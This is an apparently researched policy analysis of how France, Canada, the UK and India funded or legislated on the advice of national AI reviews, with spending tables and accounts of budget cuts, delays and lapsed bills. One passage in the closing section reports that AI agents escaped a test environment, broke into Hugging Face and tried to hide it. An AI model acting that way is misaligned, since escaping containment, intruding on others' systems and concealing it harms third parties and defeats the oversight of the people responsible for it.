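When a government accepts a proposal for new research centres, a minister announces a sum, officials write a call for bids, and universities apply. In France the national research agency, the ANR, then convenes an international jury, sends the prime minister a list of winners, signs contracts with them and pays them in instalments over several years. Since late 2021 most of the money has come from France 2030, a €54 billion investment plan. Any of its decisions above €15 million needs approval from a committee of senior officials and then from the prime minister, which takes months.

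Spending has a separate figure at each stage. Planned money is what ministers have set aside, committed money is what the state has signed contracts for, and paid money is what recipients have received. These figures can differ widely, as they did for AI Clusters, a programme of university centres that the government announced in November 2021. Ministers later cut its budget from €450 million to €360 million and its length from seven years to five. The state made its first commitments in November 2024, two years after the universities had submitted their bids, and had paid out €61 million by 30 June 2025.

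Recommendations to fund research are the easiest to adopt. Universities want the money and already have people who can spend it. Parliament only has to approve the budget, and no company has to change what it does. Ministers can also choose almost any amount, because half the money still pays for half the professorships, whereas half a school curriculum reform may achieve nothing. Grants also end by themselves, so a later government that loses interest doesn't have to cancel anything.

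### What followed the Villani report

Cédric Villani delivered the report in March 2018, and President Macron announced a national AI strategy the next day, with about €1.5 billion of state money up to 2022. The strategy had four themes: research and higher education, open data, help for the sectors that AI would affect most, and ethics. The auditors found that officials concentrated on research and left most of the rest aside.

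The money came largely from existing programmes so that ministers could announce the strategy quickly. As a result, officials had great difficulty reconstructing the spending figures for the auditors, who arrived at the following estimates.

| Part of the first phase, 2018–2022 | Planned (€ million) | Committed (€ million) | Committed as share of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | 445 | 588 | 132% |
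| Defence and security | 410 | 366 | 89% |
| Public services and data | 154 | 204 | 132% |
| AI in the economy | 390 | 114 | 29% |
| Higher education below doctoral level | 128 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 1,527 | 1,272 | 83% |

Research spending exceeded its budget partly because of how officials counted it. Existing institutes that do contract research with companies spent about €160 million on AI, four times the 2018 forecast. That would account for roughly €120 million of the €143 million overshoot. The defence money was only loosely part of the strategy, because the armed forces ministry managed it separately.

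Villani proposed a network of interdisciplinary AI institutes and a supercomputer for AI research, and the state funded both. In April 2019, a jury chose four institutes, in Paris, Grenoble, Toulouse and Nice. They signed their agreements in the summer of 2020 and got properly under way in 2021, about three years after the report. Inria, the national computing research institute, estimates that in four years they brought together more than 500 researchers, financed nearly 500 doctoral students and postdocs, and trained more than 13,000 people a year.

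The auditors had reservations about the design. The jury judged individual projects more than the strength of the universities behind them, and so turned down Paris-Saclay, one of the country's main research universities. The institutes also had only four years of funding, fewer than their German equivalents.

The supercomputer, Jean Zay, opened in 2019 with 16 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second), compared with 200 for the American machine Summit. Extensions raised this to 37 petaflops by 2022 and later to 126. Researchers who publish their results can use it free of charge, and requests still exceed five times the time available. The strategy funded the hardware, but the CNRS, the national research organisation that runs Jean Zay, alone pays the electricity bill of about €3.4 million a year.

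### What the state dropped or could not deliver

Villani wanted to triple the number of people trained in AI within three years. The state spent none of the money it had set aside for courses, although the institutes did some teaching. Villani also wanted to at least double starting salaries for public researchers, but the state did not do so. People the auditors interviewed still cited low pay as one reason France had attracted fewer researchers from abroad than it hoped.

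In October 2021 the prime minister announced a related €77 million research programme on digital technology and education, but the state cancelled it after more than two years of preparation. Other ideas went ahead outside the strategy. For example, Villani had asked for a public laboratory on how AI changes work, and the labour ministry and Inria set up LaborIA without money from the AI budget.

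The state committed about €80 million to the shared health data platform that Villani proposed, but the project ran into legal problems. The platform opened early, in April 2020, because of the pandemic, and stored its data with an American cloud company. That October the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, held that nobody could entirely rule out a request from American intelligence services for access. The government promised to move the data to a European host within two years but missed that deadline. In January 2022 it stopped seeking the privacy regulator's permission to hold a copy of the main national health database because it expected a refusal. It announced a tender for a new host in July 2025, seven years after Villani's report, with the service due in the summer of 2026.

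The part meant to spread AI through the economy achieved less than its budget suggests. In one programme, companies and public bodies set problems for AI firms to solve, but only about one in ten of those organisations used the solutions.

### A second phase before the second review

The government announced the second phase in November 2021 without having evaluated the first, nearly two years before it set up the AI Commission. The stated aim was to spread AI through the economy. Ministers promised €1.5 billion of state money but eventually planned €1.055 billion, about two-thirds of it for research and advanced training.

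| Part of the second phase, to 30 June 2025 | Planned (€ million) | Committed (€ million) | Paid (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and higher education | 688 | 525 | 136 |
| Generative AI and computing | 136 | 109 | 50 |
| Embedded, energy-saving and trustworthy AI | 221 | 185 | 95 |
| Adoption of AI by companies | 10 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Total | 1,055 | 830 | 289 |

Ministers promised research money most readily, but it was the slowest to be paid out, because juries, contracts and instalments take time. Money for hardware was paid much faster. Officials announced an extension of the Jean Zay supercomputer in June 2023, committed €40 million that December and had paid nearly all of it by mid-2025. Excluding that purchase, only 15% of the money committed to generative AI had been paid out.

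The only programme that directly helped companies adopt AI received 1% of the budget, although adoption was the phase's main goal. Ministers cut its planned funding from €25 million to €10 million in 2023. About 700 small and medium-sized companies paid for a subsidised review of how they could use AI, and 120 went on to plan a project. Officials dropped a final stage in which advisers would have helped companies try out a system, because there was not enough money. The national AI coordinator thought the programme could not reach enough companies to matter, and the government did not renew the programme's budget.

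Ministers also overstated the totals. The government claimed in *Faire de la France une puissance de l’IA* (2025), a February press kit from the Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle, that more than €2.5 billion had been "investis" (invested) since 2018. That is roughly what it had planned over both phases. The commitments in the two tables come to about €2.1 billion, even though they run to four months after the press kit.

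### What became of the commission's advice

In March 2024 the AI Commission asked for about €5 billion a year for five years. The state had been committing an average of €250 million a year in the first phase of its AI strategy and €280 million in the second. These figures aren't fully comparable, since the commission also counted chips, investment funds and other things outside the strategy. Across all of France 2030, the state had committed €3.4 billion to AI by the end of 2024, or about €1 billion a year, which is still about a fifth of the request.

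An interministerial committee announced the government's main decisions on 6 February 2025, days before an international AI summit in Paris. It set out a third phase with four priorities: computing, talent, wider use of AI, and trust. The committee gave no funding amounts for its measures on computing and chips. Ministers added details at trade fairs and investment events over the following months. The table lists the commission's main proposals, each with the closest decision up to November 2025.

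| Commission's proposal | Nearest decision | Money |
|---|---|---|
| A €10 billion investment fund for AI | No new fund; Bpifrance, the public investment bank, to support the sector | €10 billion by 2029 |
| Tax rules to steer household savings into innovation | Not adopted | None |
| France as a major centre of computing power | 35 sites identified for data centres, faster permits | €70 million, already in an earlier cloud plan |
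| A European industry in AI chips | Support for new kinds of chip and related software | €25 million |
| Better conditions for AI researchers in the public sector | Professorships for universities that create permanent posts | €40 million, postponed from the second phase |
| AI in all higher education courses | A further review, in July 2025 | €300–500 million needed over five years, none budgeted |
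| AI in public services | Ministry roadmaps, not presented | About €100 million a year needed, none budgeted |
| Capacity to evaluate AI systems | Inesia, an institute that links existing public bodies | €36 million planned, none committed by June 2025 |
| Easier access to health data for research | Case-by-case authorisation kept; tender for a new data host | No sum given |
| An international fund for AI in the public interest | Current AI, a foundation launched at the Paris summit | $400 million from several funders |

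The state rejected the €10 billion fund but put the same amount toward the same purpose through a bank it already owned. The government can hope to recover some of this money because a public bank lends it or buys shares with it, whereas money spent on teachers' salaries can't be recovered.

The auditors list five amounts in the 2025 announcements for the third phase: €100 million for ambitious AI projects in industry, €100 million for French cloud companies, €70 million for computing, €40 million for professorships and €25 million for chips. Of that €335 million, €210 million had already appeared in earlier plans. They judged the third phase's announcements to be far below the yearly averages of the first two, at a time when they thought the stakes were higher than ever.

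The largest figure from the summit was €109 billion of private investment, mostly for data centres. Investors, some of them foreign, will decide how much of that to spend. The government's part is to find land, speed up permits and offer cheap electricity. This is a sensible policy, but the commission had asked for public spending.

### What the auditors credited and what they asked for

Despite these figures, the Cour des comptes credited the strategy's first phase with giving French AI research a structure it had lacked, and the second with reacting quickly to generative AI. France had one company working on generative models at the start of 2023 and soon had about ten. The national coordinator often met founders before they had set up a company or chosen a country to base it in.

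It is hard to tell how much of this the strategy caused. By June 2025 the state had paid €9 million from its main fund for generative AI, while French AI start-ups raised €1.9 billion in 2024. The auditors cite France's rise from 13th to fifth in the Global AI Index, a ranking of countries, and date it to September 2025. The government had already reported the same rise in February 2025. It happened about a year earlier than the auditors thought, before most of the second-phase money had been paid.

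They criticized the state for doing little to prepare non-specialists for AI, whether in schools, universities, ordinary companies or its own offices, and for spending none of the strategy's money on AI in public services after 2022. They also objected that ministers had started a third phase without evaluating the first two or comparing France with other countries. The AI Commission's report did not fill that gap, since it was not presented as an evaluation.

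The auditors made ten non-binding recommendations to the government. The first was to create a secretariat-general for AI under the prime minister by the end of 2025, with its own budget and authority over the other bodies involved. It would replace a national coordinator who worked inside the economy ministry with little more than one deputy. The other nine were to form a strategy by February 2026, covering among other things training, computing built with private partners, and public contracts for French AI companies.

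An earlier audit gives some idea of how ministers treat such advice. In April 2023 the same institution made seven recommendations on AI research. By the institution's own count, the state had carried out four by late 2025 and two in part. The completed ones included a steering committee, a set of indicators and clearer missions for the research centres. The one not carried out asked the ministry responsible for higher education and research to forecast how many teachers and researchers with AI training the country would need, and to plan courses to match.

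### Canada paid first and asked later

Canada adopted a similar research policy without commissioning a review. In the federal budget of March 2017, a year before Villani reported, the government set aside C$125 million for a Pan-Canadian AI Strategy. It gave the money to CIFAR, a research organisation that had supported work on neural networks since the early 2000s, when few others would. CIFAR used it to fund professorships and three institutes: Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton.

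Canada's finance minister could decide whom to fund without a report because the country already had some of the field's best-known researchers, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, and an organisation that knew them. The government extended the strategy in the 2021 budget with up to $443.8 million over ten years, a longer funding period than the French institutes ever had.

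In April 2024, shortly before that year's budget, the Canadian government promised another $2.4 billion for AI. About $2 billion was for computing power. The rest included $200 million to help start-ups in the regions, $100 million to help smaller companies adopt AI, $50 million for workers whose jobs AI might disrupt, and $50 million for an AI safety institute. It also included $5.1 million for an office to enforce an AI bill that never became law.

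In June 2024, after ministers had fixed the amount of computing money, officials opened a public consultation on how to spend it. The task force followed in 2025, and the 2026 strategy drew on the same money.

### Did the French reviews cause the spending?

Officials had almost certainly worked out the €1.5 billion beforehand, since Macron announced it the day after receiving Villani's report. Much of it was existing money under a new heading. The auditors describe France as following a movement that had begun in several countries in the mid-2010s, and Canada was one of them. France would probably have put more money into AI research in 2018 even without Villani's report.

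France's review may still have raised the amount of public money. Canada's $125 million was worth less than €90 million at the time, and France planned to spend about five times as much on research alone. But France also has a larger population and a larger state research system, and comparing only two countries can't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of a review.

Villani's influence is easier to see in how France spent the money. The institutes and the supercomputer closely match his report's proposals. The AI Clusters grew partly out of the institutes, so one proposal from 2018 still affects where French AI research happens. A different adviser might have recommended spreading the same sum across many laboratories.

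The evidence that the second review changed public spending is weaker. Ministers announced the second phase before the commission existed, and they turned towards generative AI in June 2023, three months before they set the commission up. The €10 billion through Bpifrance, which matches the commission's figure, and the Current AI foundation can plausibly be traced to the commission. Anne Bouverot, who co-chaired it, was also Macron's envoy for the Paris summit where the foundation began, and could argue for the idea in person.

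The hardest test of either review is whether ministers funded proposals they had no reason to fund apart from the review. Villani's plans for training and the commission's plans for universities and public services fit that description fairly well, because Canada's early strategy contained little like them and no organised group of researchers was waiting for the money. France left most of these proposals without a budget.

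## Funding delayed or reversed: early UK reviews and India's AI mission

A recommendation can lose its funding even after a budget announcement, or wait years for approval. In August 2024 a new British government cancelled an £800 million supercomputer that its predecessor had announced on a review's advice, then promised it again ten months later. In India, two reviews called for a national AI programme in 2018, but the cabinet did not approve such a programme until March 2024, after a dispute between two parts of the government over who should run it.

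### From the Hall-Pesenti review to the AI Council

Business secretary Greg Clark and culture secretary Karen Bradley commissioned Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti to write the 2017 review, according to Trendall (2017), *Government urged to create dedicated AI programme for public sector*. On 26 April 2018, six months after the review was published, the government announced an AI Sector Deal, an agreement in which ministers and an industry each promise money and action. The government wrote in the deal that it was responding to the Hall-Pesenti recommendations.

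Ministers valued the deal at £1 billion. *UK Government goes all in on AI* (Finextra, 2018), a reprint of the press release, lists almost £300 million of new private investment and more than £300 million of newly allocated public money for research. The remaining £400 million or so presumably came from earlier commitments.

The government also set up two bodies. The Office for AI was a team of civil servants responsible for delivering the deal's commitments, according to the UK government's *AI Sector Deal one year on*. The AI Council, which Hall and Pesenti had recommended, brought together outside experts to advise ministers. The entrepreneur Tabitha Goldstaub chaired it, and Hall joined as "Skills Champion".

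In January 2021 the council published an AI Roadmap that recommended, among other things, a national AI strategy. The government published one that September. In a 2023 notice titled *AI Council*, UK government officials credited the council with a key role in the strategy and in a later white paper on AI regulation. They were closing the council at the time, and such notices tend to be generous, but the order of events fits the claim.

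The AI Council met for the last time on 21 June 2023. In October 2023, Paul Scully, a junior minister, told Parliament that the members' terms had ended and that the department wanted a wider group of advisers, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023). No statute protected the council, so ministers could close it without anyone's consent. They were also putting their effort into a new Frontier AI Taskforce, which became today's AI Security Institute, and that shift may have contributed more to the closure than the expired terms.

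The Office for AI ended more quietly, when it was absorbed into DSIT, the science and technology department that Rishi Sunak created in 2023. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop called DSIT's abolition in 2026 short-termism because the hard work of setting it up had only just ended. The sector deal formally ended on 23 June 2025, when the UK government marked *AI Sector Deal One Year On* (2019) as withdrawn and published a new industrial strategy.

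No minister ever rejected the Hall-Pesenti review. Its main institutions lasted about four years, and each then gave way to something newer.

### A supercomputer announced, cancelled and restored

Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and vice president of research at Google, led the panel for the next British review, on the country's computing needs. The UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute*, published on 6 March 2023, found that Britain had 1.3% of the world's supercomputing capacity and that its best machine ranked 28th.

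The panel set dates for most of its 10 recommendations. It wanted an AI Research Resource with at least 3,000 top-grade AI chips by summer 2023, a national roadmap by spring 2024, and an exascale supercomputer, capable of at least one exaflop, by 2026. Supercomputer rankings count high-precision arithmetic, so an exaflop on that measure is much harder to reach than an exaflop in the government's figures for AI computing. techUK's *Compute infrastructure and the AI Opportunities Action Plan* dates the first official commitment to an exascale machine to 2018.

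On the day of publication, the government told Parliament that it would carry out two of the most important recommendations immediately and answer the rest "in due course", according to Hansard. In that month's budget, it promised "in the region of £900 million" in total for the supercomputer and the AI Research Resource.

The promised £900 million was subject to "the usual business case processes", in which officials must show that a project is worth its cost before they can spend on it. An MP asked which department's budget would supply the money. George Freeman, the science minister, repeated the condition on 22 March and named no department, according to Parallel Parliament's *ICT* (2023).

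In October 2023 ministers chose the University of Edinburgh as the site, and that autumn they promised a further £500 million for the AI Research Resource. The university had already started building, and by the following summer it had spent £31 million on housing for the machine.

Labour won the July 2024 election and within a month shelved both sums, £1.3 billion in all. According to the BBC's *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*, DSIT said that the previous government had promised the money but never allocated it in the department's budget, and that ministers faced "billions of pounds of unfunded commitments". The Conservative shadow secretary, Andrew Griffith, replied that officials had expected the department to underspend that year.

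Both statements could be true, because one year's underspend does not pay for a machine that takes several years to build and run. Freeman's answer in 2023 fits Labour's account better, since a minister with a budget line could have named it. Still, the new government could have kept the project under review until Matt Clifford finished the AI plan that ministers had asked him for only a week earlier.

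Ministers kept £300 million for the AI Research Resource because officials had already distributed it, according to City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite*. The money paid for Isambard-AI, the Bristol machine. In this case ministers cut funding that had only been promised and kept funding already under contract, which is a more useful distinction than whether a budget speech had mentioned the money. The panel had wanted the resource by summer 2023, but in June 2025 the government was still describing it as due to start soon.

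On 11 June 2025 the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, restored the Edinburgh supercomputer with up to £750 million. *Scotland to host UK's national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment* commits officials to finding a size that gives value for money and suits a wide range of users, but it does not promise an exascale machine. The national roadmap, which the panel had wanted in spring 2024, followed on 17 July 2025.

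The university's supercomputing centre, EPCC, began buying the machine at the end of July 2026. It expects to name the supplier in early 2027 and plans to open the service in early 2028, about two years after the panel's date. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, visited in September 2026 to sign the last beam of the building's steel frame, according to EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026).

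The new room should at least have enough power for an exascale machine. It will have 24 megawatts for the computer itself, and Frontier, the American system that in 2022 became the first to officially reach exascale, used about 21.

Mark Parsons, EPCC's director, called the slow progress disappointing in the centre's autumn newsletter, EPCC (2026), but said scientists had used the time to adapt common programs to the newer type of hardware. The delay will also leave a gap between national supercomputers, which the £750 million does not reflect. The public research funder is closing the existing one, ARCHER2 in Edinburgh, more than 12 months before its replacement arrives, a decision Parsons called inexplicable.

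### India's mission without an owner

In India no election intervened. The same party led the government throughout, and the 2018 proposals stalled anyway.

The commerce ministry's task force under V. Kamakoti submitted its report on 19 January 2018. Its main proposal was an inter-ministerial National Artificial Intelligence Mission to serve as the lead agency for AI across government. The Hans India (2018) put the cost at Rs 1,200 crore (12 billion rupees) over five years.

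Within three weeks the government had given the subject to its think tank, NITI Aayog. The finance minister announced in the budget speech on 1 February that NITI Aayog would lead a national AI programme. On 8 February a committee of the most senior civil servants asked it to write the strategy, according to the official release reprinted as SCC Online's *Finalisation of National Artificial Intelligence Mission* (2018). The task force's report did not become public until 21 March, according to *The AI Task Force Report* (Hickok, Mohandas and Barooah, 2018). By then there was no obvious body to take up Kamakoti's proposal for a lead agency.

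NITI Aayog published its strategy on 4 June 2018, focusing on five sectors, including healthcare, agriculture and education. At least three parts of the government, including the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology with its four AI committees, could now claim responsibility for AI policy.

This overlap led to a dispute over funding. NITI Aayog asked for Rs 7,500 crore over three years to fund five centres for basic research, 20 for applied work and a cloud computing platform called AIRAWAT. Electronics B2B reported that the electronics ministry objected several times to the think tank's role and sent the finance ministry a rival proposal for Rs 400 crore. A NITI Aayog official replied that AI "cannot be a monopoly of one ministry", according to Entrackr.

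Before this argument was settled, the acting finance minister, Piyush Goyal, announced a National Centre for Artificial Intelligence in the February 2019 budget speech. Tech Observer's *2019 Budget Speech* (2019) reported that it would probably open by July, with Rs 400–450 crore, close to the amount in the ministry's proposal. By September it had not opened, and Electronics For You's *Finance Ministry Finally Clears NITI Aayog’s Rs 7,000 Cr AI Plan* attributed the delay to the "long-standing tiff" between the two bodies.

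As that headline indicates, the finance ministry had by then cleared most of NITI Aayog's request, but the plan still needed cabinet approval. To remove the duplication, the government set up a panel under its principal scientific adviser, K. VijayRaghavan, that included the chief executive of NITI Aayog and the top official of the electronics ministry. The electronics ministry would eventually run the national mission and NITI Aayog would help with planning, according to Indian Infrastructure's *MeitY gets go-ahead to implement National AI Mission*.

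Most of this account comes from unnamed officials talking to journalists, who may have exaggerated the quarrel's importance. The public record is consistent with it. According to India Business & Trade's *National strategy for AI in the pipeline*, the planning minister, Rao Inderjit Singh, told the lower house of parliament that the government would soon settle how to implement the 2018 strategy. He added that an existing science ministry programme would carry out some of its recommendations.

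The dispute explains only part of the delay. The ministry got its go-ahead about two years after a budget speech announced the programme, so in 2020 or 2021. The cabinet then took more than two further years to approve a mission. The pandemic probably accounts for some of that time. The launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 probably helped make the subject urgent again.

### What came back in 2024

On 7 March 2024, India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission with a budget of Rs 10,372 crore over five years, about $1.25 billion at the time. The table compares the mission with the earlier proposals, using Carnegie Endowment (2018) and Digital Watch's *India* for the task force, and Inc42's *Cabinet Approves IndiaAI Mission, Allocates INR 10,372 Cr To Spur AI Innovation* for much of the mission. GPUs are the chips used to train and run most AI models.

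| Proposed in 2018 or 2019 | Proposed by | Closest part of the IndiaAI Mission |
|---|---|---|
| A national AI mission shared among ministries, Rs 1,200 crore over five years | Task force | A national mission under the electronics ministry, Rs 10,372 crore over five years |
| Digital data banks, marketplaces and exchanges | Task force | A platform for datasets and an AI marketplace |
| Six new centres | Task force | IndiaAI Innovation Centre |
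| 25 centres for basic and applied research | NITI Aayog | IndiaAI Innovation Centre |
| AIRAWAT, a cloud computing platform | NITI Aayog | More than 10,000 GPUs through partnerships with companies |
| Priority sectors such as healthcare and agriculture | NITI Aayog | A programme for applications in similar sectors |
| None | – | Large AI models built in India |

The budget is more than eight times what the task force requested, but at about Rs 2,070 crore a year, it is smaller than NITI Aayog's request of Rs 2,500 crore a year.

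The purpose had changed too. The task force wanted India to treat AI as a way to solve problems on a large scale, not only as a source of growth. In 2024 the prime minister's office stressed "tech sovereignty" (PMIndia, *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*, 2024). Sovereignty is a better argument for funding chips and Indian-built models than for funding data banks, and the spending has favoured chips and models.

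In Business Today's *Good funding can help us catch up with advanced AI world* (April 2018), Kamakoti described the lack of clean data as a major problem. Computing now takes over 40% of the mission's budget. Sahdev argues in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026) that this is a mistake, because computing gets cheaper every year without public help, while nobody else will collect data in India's many languages. Sahdev may be too confident that cheaper chips solve the problem, since the developers of the largest models keep buying more of them. But the complaint is close to the one Kamakoti made eight years earlier.

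### Spending and delivery

The official spending figures, which a parliamentary committee published in early 2026, are very low. ThePrint's *MeitY failed to convince finance ministry for funds for key tech initiatives* (2026) summarises them. India's financial year starts in April.

| Financial year | Revised estimate (Rs crore) | Spent (Rs crore) | Share spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 173 | 19.24 | 11% |
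| 2025–26, to December | 800 | 256.86 | 32% |

Together that is Rs 276 crore, or 2.7% of the five-year total, 21 months after the cabinet's approval. For 2026–27 the ministry asked for Rs 2,000 crore and got Rs 1,000 crore. Even if the mission spent its full 2025–26 estimate and spends all of the new allocation, it will have used only about 18% of its money after three of its five years.

Ministry officials told the committee that setting up the institution, consulting and writing guidelines had taken time, and that spending had recently sped up. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When India's AI Ambitions Met Fiscal Reality* puts spending at about Rs 1,100 crore, four times the committee's figure. The committee's figure is safer because it comes from budget data.

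The delivery figures look much better. In December 2025 the government's Press Information Bureau reported more than 38,000 GPUs, nearly four times the original target, available to users at a subsidised Rs 65 an hour. By August 2026, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), the government had:

- selected 20 proposals for Indian foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses)
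- approved 237 projects for subsidised computing, with 9.3 million GPU hours
- supported 62 prototype applications, and 20 that were in use
- approved 58 AI centres of excellence

Spending was low despite the high GPU count because the government did not buy the chips. Private companies own them and sign up to rent them out, and the state subsidises the hours that approved users rent. Fourteen companies had won bids to supply GPUs by October 2026 and were likely to offer capacity to foreign customers too, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026).

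The 38,000 figure therefore counts the chips companies have offered and gives little indication of how much they are used. The 9.3 million hours would keep that many chips busy for about ten days. The developers of the 20 foundation models may have separate allocations, which would raise the total hours considerably. Nearly everything on the August list is an output. The 20 applications in use come closest to outcomes, but the figure doesn't show how many people use them.

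### Putting a date on "lapsed"

The status of three of these recommendations changed as follows.

| Recommendation | End of 2019 | End of 2022 | End of 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: an AI Council (2017) | Running | Running | Closed | Closed |
| UK: an exascale supercomputer (2023) | Not yet recommended | Not yet recommended | Cancelled | Building under way, machine not chosen |
| India: a national AI mission (2018) | No cabinet approval | No cabinet approval | Approved | Running, mostly unspent |

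The evidence at the end of 2022 suggested that India's national AI mission had lapsed. No minister had refused it, but nearly five years had passed without a cabinet decision. The evidence at the end of 2024 suggested that funding for the Edinburgh supercomputer had been reversed. Each conclusion was out of date within 15 months.

Scoring a review after only a year or two will therefore miss some late successes. It can also include successes that don't last, such as the AI Council, which would have counted as one in 2022 but ended the next summer.

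The link between the original recommendation and the eventual funding is fairly clear in the Edinburgh case, because the site, the university and the purpose stayed the same, and ministers publicly cancelled the project and then publicly restored it. The link is less clear in India, where the mission returned with a different owner, a much larger budget and a component that nobody had proposed in 2018. The electronics ministry had wanted to run such a programme since at least 2019, and after ChatGPT's release many governments with no earlier report to revive also decided to pay for chips. Kamakoti's task force proposed a national AI mission six years before India had one, but the record does not show that the cabinet acted because of its report.

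## Binding rules for AI developers: Canada, the UK, India and the EU contrast

Recommendations to put legal duties on companies that build AI have had much less success than recommendations to fund AI projects. Ministers could revive the Edinburgh supercomputer and India's AI mission by funding them, but legal duties require a statute or a rule made under one. Canada's government published a bill, which died. British ministers have promised one since 2024 but never published a draft. India's government decided that existing law was enough for now. In the US, President Trump revoked the one federal reporting duty on developers and then ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws.

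Of the five countries, only France has binding rules for AI developers, and they come from the European Union's AI Act rather than the French government. The Act grew partly out of advice from an expert group.

### Canada's bill, and what the task force wanted instead

In June 2022 Canada's innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, introduced Bill C-27. It combined a new privacy law for business, a tribunal to hear privacy cases, and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA).

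AIDA would have bound companies. Anyone responsible for an AI system would first have had to work out whether it was "high-impact". If it was, the company would have had to:

- identify and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, and check that its measures worked
- publish a plain-language description of the system
- tell the minister if the system caused, or was likely to cause, material harm

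The minister could have demanded records, ordered an audit, and told a company to stop using or offering a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. Fines for breaking these duties would have gone up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever was greater. A few criminal offences, such as knowingly releasing a system likely to cause serious harm, would have carried higher fines and possible prison terms.

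The bill had several defects. It did not define "high-impact", the term on which every duty depended, and left the definition to later regulations. The ministry expected the Act to take effect no earlier than 2025. The commissioner enforcing it would be an official in the ministry that also promoted the AI industry. Officials had not consulted the public on the AI part before introducing the bill, so critics raised their objections when the text was already in Parliament. In late 2023 Champagne offered amendments that listed classes of high-impact use, such as hiring and health care, and added duties for general-purpose systems.

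Bundling AIDA with privacy legislation then hurt its chances. Unlike the annual US defence bill, C-27 was not certain to pass, and the Commons industry committee took up the privacy part first, in April 2024, and did not get past it. On 6 January 2025 Justin Trudeau announced his resignation as prime minister and Parliament was prorogued, which ends all unfinished government bills. AIDA had been before Parliament for two and a half years. The most capable systems were left with only a voluntary code for generative AI, which Champagne had launched in 2023 as a stopgap until the Act took effect.

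On the 2025 task force, Mary Wells came closest to asking for the bill's return, proposing risk tiers and an independent regulator. Taylor Owen, who wrote on safety and public trust, argued for government oversight in *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force*, partly on the grounds that 85% of Canadians want it and only 46% trust AI systems. But he concluded that Canada did not need a standalone AI act. Most of the proposals could go into an amended Online Harms Act, extended to cover AI platforms, and an amended Consumer Privacy Protection Act.

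Neither the privacy act nor the online harms bill was in force. The privacy act was the first part of C-27 and died with it, and the online harms bill died the same day, so both would have to start again. They also suit harms such as impersonation, chatbots that fail people in a mental-health crisis, and misuse of personal data, and neither is an obvious place for a duty to test models for dangerous abilities before release.

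Ministers' choices were closer to Owen's advice than to Wells's. In the June 2026 strategy, the government promised bills on privacy and online safety but no successor to AIDA. Its safety funding went to the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which evaluates models but cannot compel companies to hand them over.

### Britain's promise to legislate

In March 2023 the UK's Conservative government published a white paper that relied on existing regulators and proposed no new law. When ministers confirmed that approach the next year, people in the technology sector warned that it could leave the country unable to act, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Could End Up "Powerless" To Prevent AI Risks*.

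Labour, by contrast, promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" in its 2024 manifesto, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). The new government made a similar commitment in the King's Speech, which sets out its programme for the parliamentary session. PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* quotes Peter Kyle, before he became technology secretary, saying this would mean writing the voluntary codes into law and requiring the leading labs to release their safety data. In its January 2025 reply to Matt Clifford, Kyle's department repeated the promise to consult on a law.

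No consultation followed that year. According to UK Parliament's published record, a witness told a parliamentary committee of rumours that ministers had postponed it until the new year. The same witness objected to the bill's planned scope, which the government had described as "tomorrow's models, not today's". If so, the bill would not have covered systems people already used.

Many of the people pressing for an AI bill wanted a much wider one than Labour had promised. On 4 June 2026 a peer called in the House of Lords for a law covering every sector, to end what the peer called a "wait-and-see, voluntary, partial, piecemeal approach" (Parallel Parliament (2026)). The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) dealt with facial recognition, the profiling of prisoners and automated discipline at work. The committee, drawn from both Houses, found that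 no single body coordinates AI regulation, and that developers are too free to pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems. A narrow bill on frontier models would have disappointed most of these campaigners, and ministers would still have had to deal with the companies.

In July 2026, Andy Burnham abolished DSIT, the department responsible for the promised bill. By then, two years had passed without a published draft. No minister had withdrawn the bill, but it appears to have lapsed.

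The new AI Taskforce did not obviously inherit it. In the launch announcement, the Cabinet Office stressed public services and growth, and took the pandemic-era Vaccines Taskforce as a model. The Vaccines Taskforce had a product to deliver, but ministers gave the AI Taskforce no deadline, no report to publish and no instruction to prepare a law.

### A summer of incidents

The missing bill became harder to ignore in July 2026, when AI agents running on an OpenAI model escaped a test environment, broke into the machine learning company Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on 4 September. In the letter, published by the House of Commons as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what reporting rules applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments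 were still enough.

Onwurah also said Clifford had a clear conflict of interest because he had taken a senior role at Anthropic and meant to go on chairing ARIA, the public research-funding agency. He was appointed at Anthropic well after the 2025 action plan, so the appointment is not evidence about his advice in the plan. It does show that governments draw their advisers and their counterparties from the same small group of people.

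Narayan's position shifted during the autumn. On 23 September Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Days later, at the Labour conference, Narayan argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because training a frontier model there was illegal under copyright law and the country lacked the power and data-centre capacity to do it anyway. Narayan therefore would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

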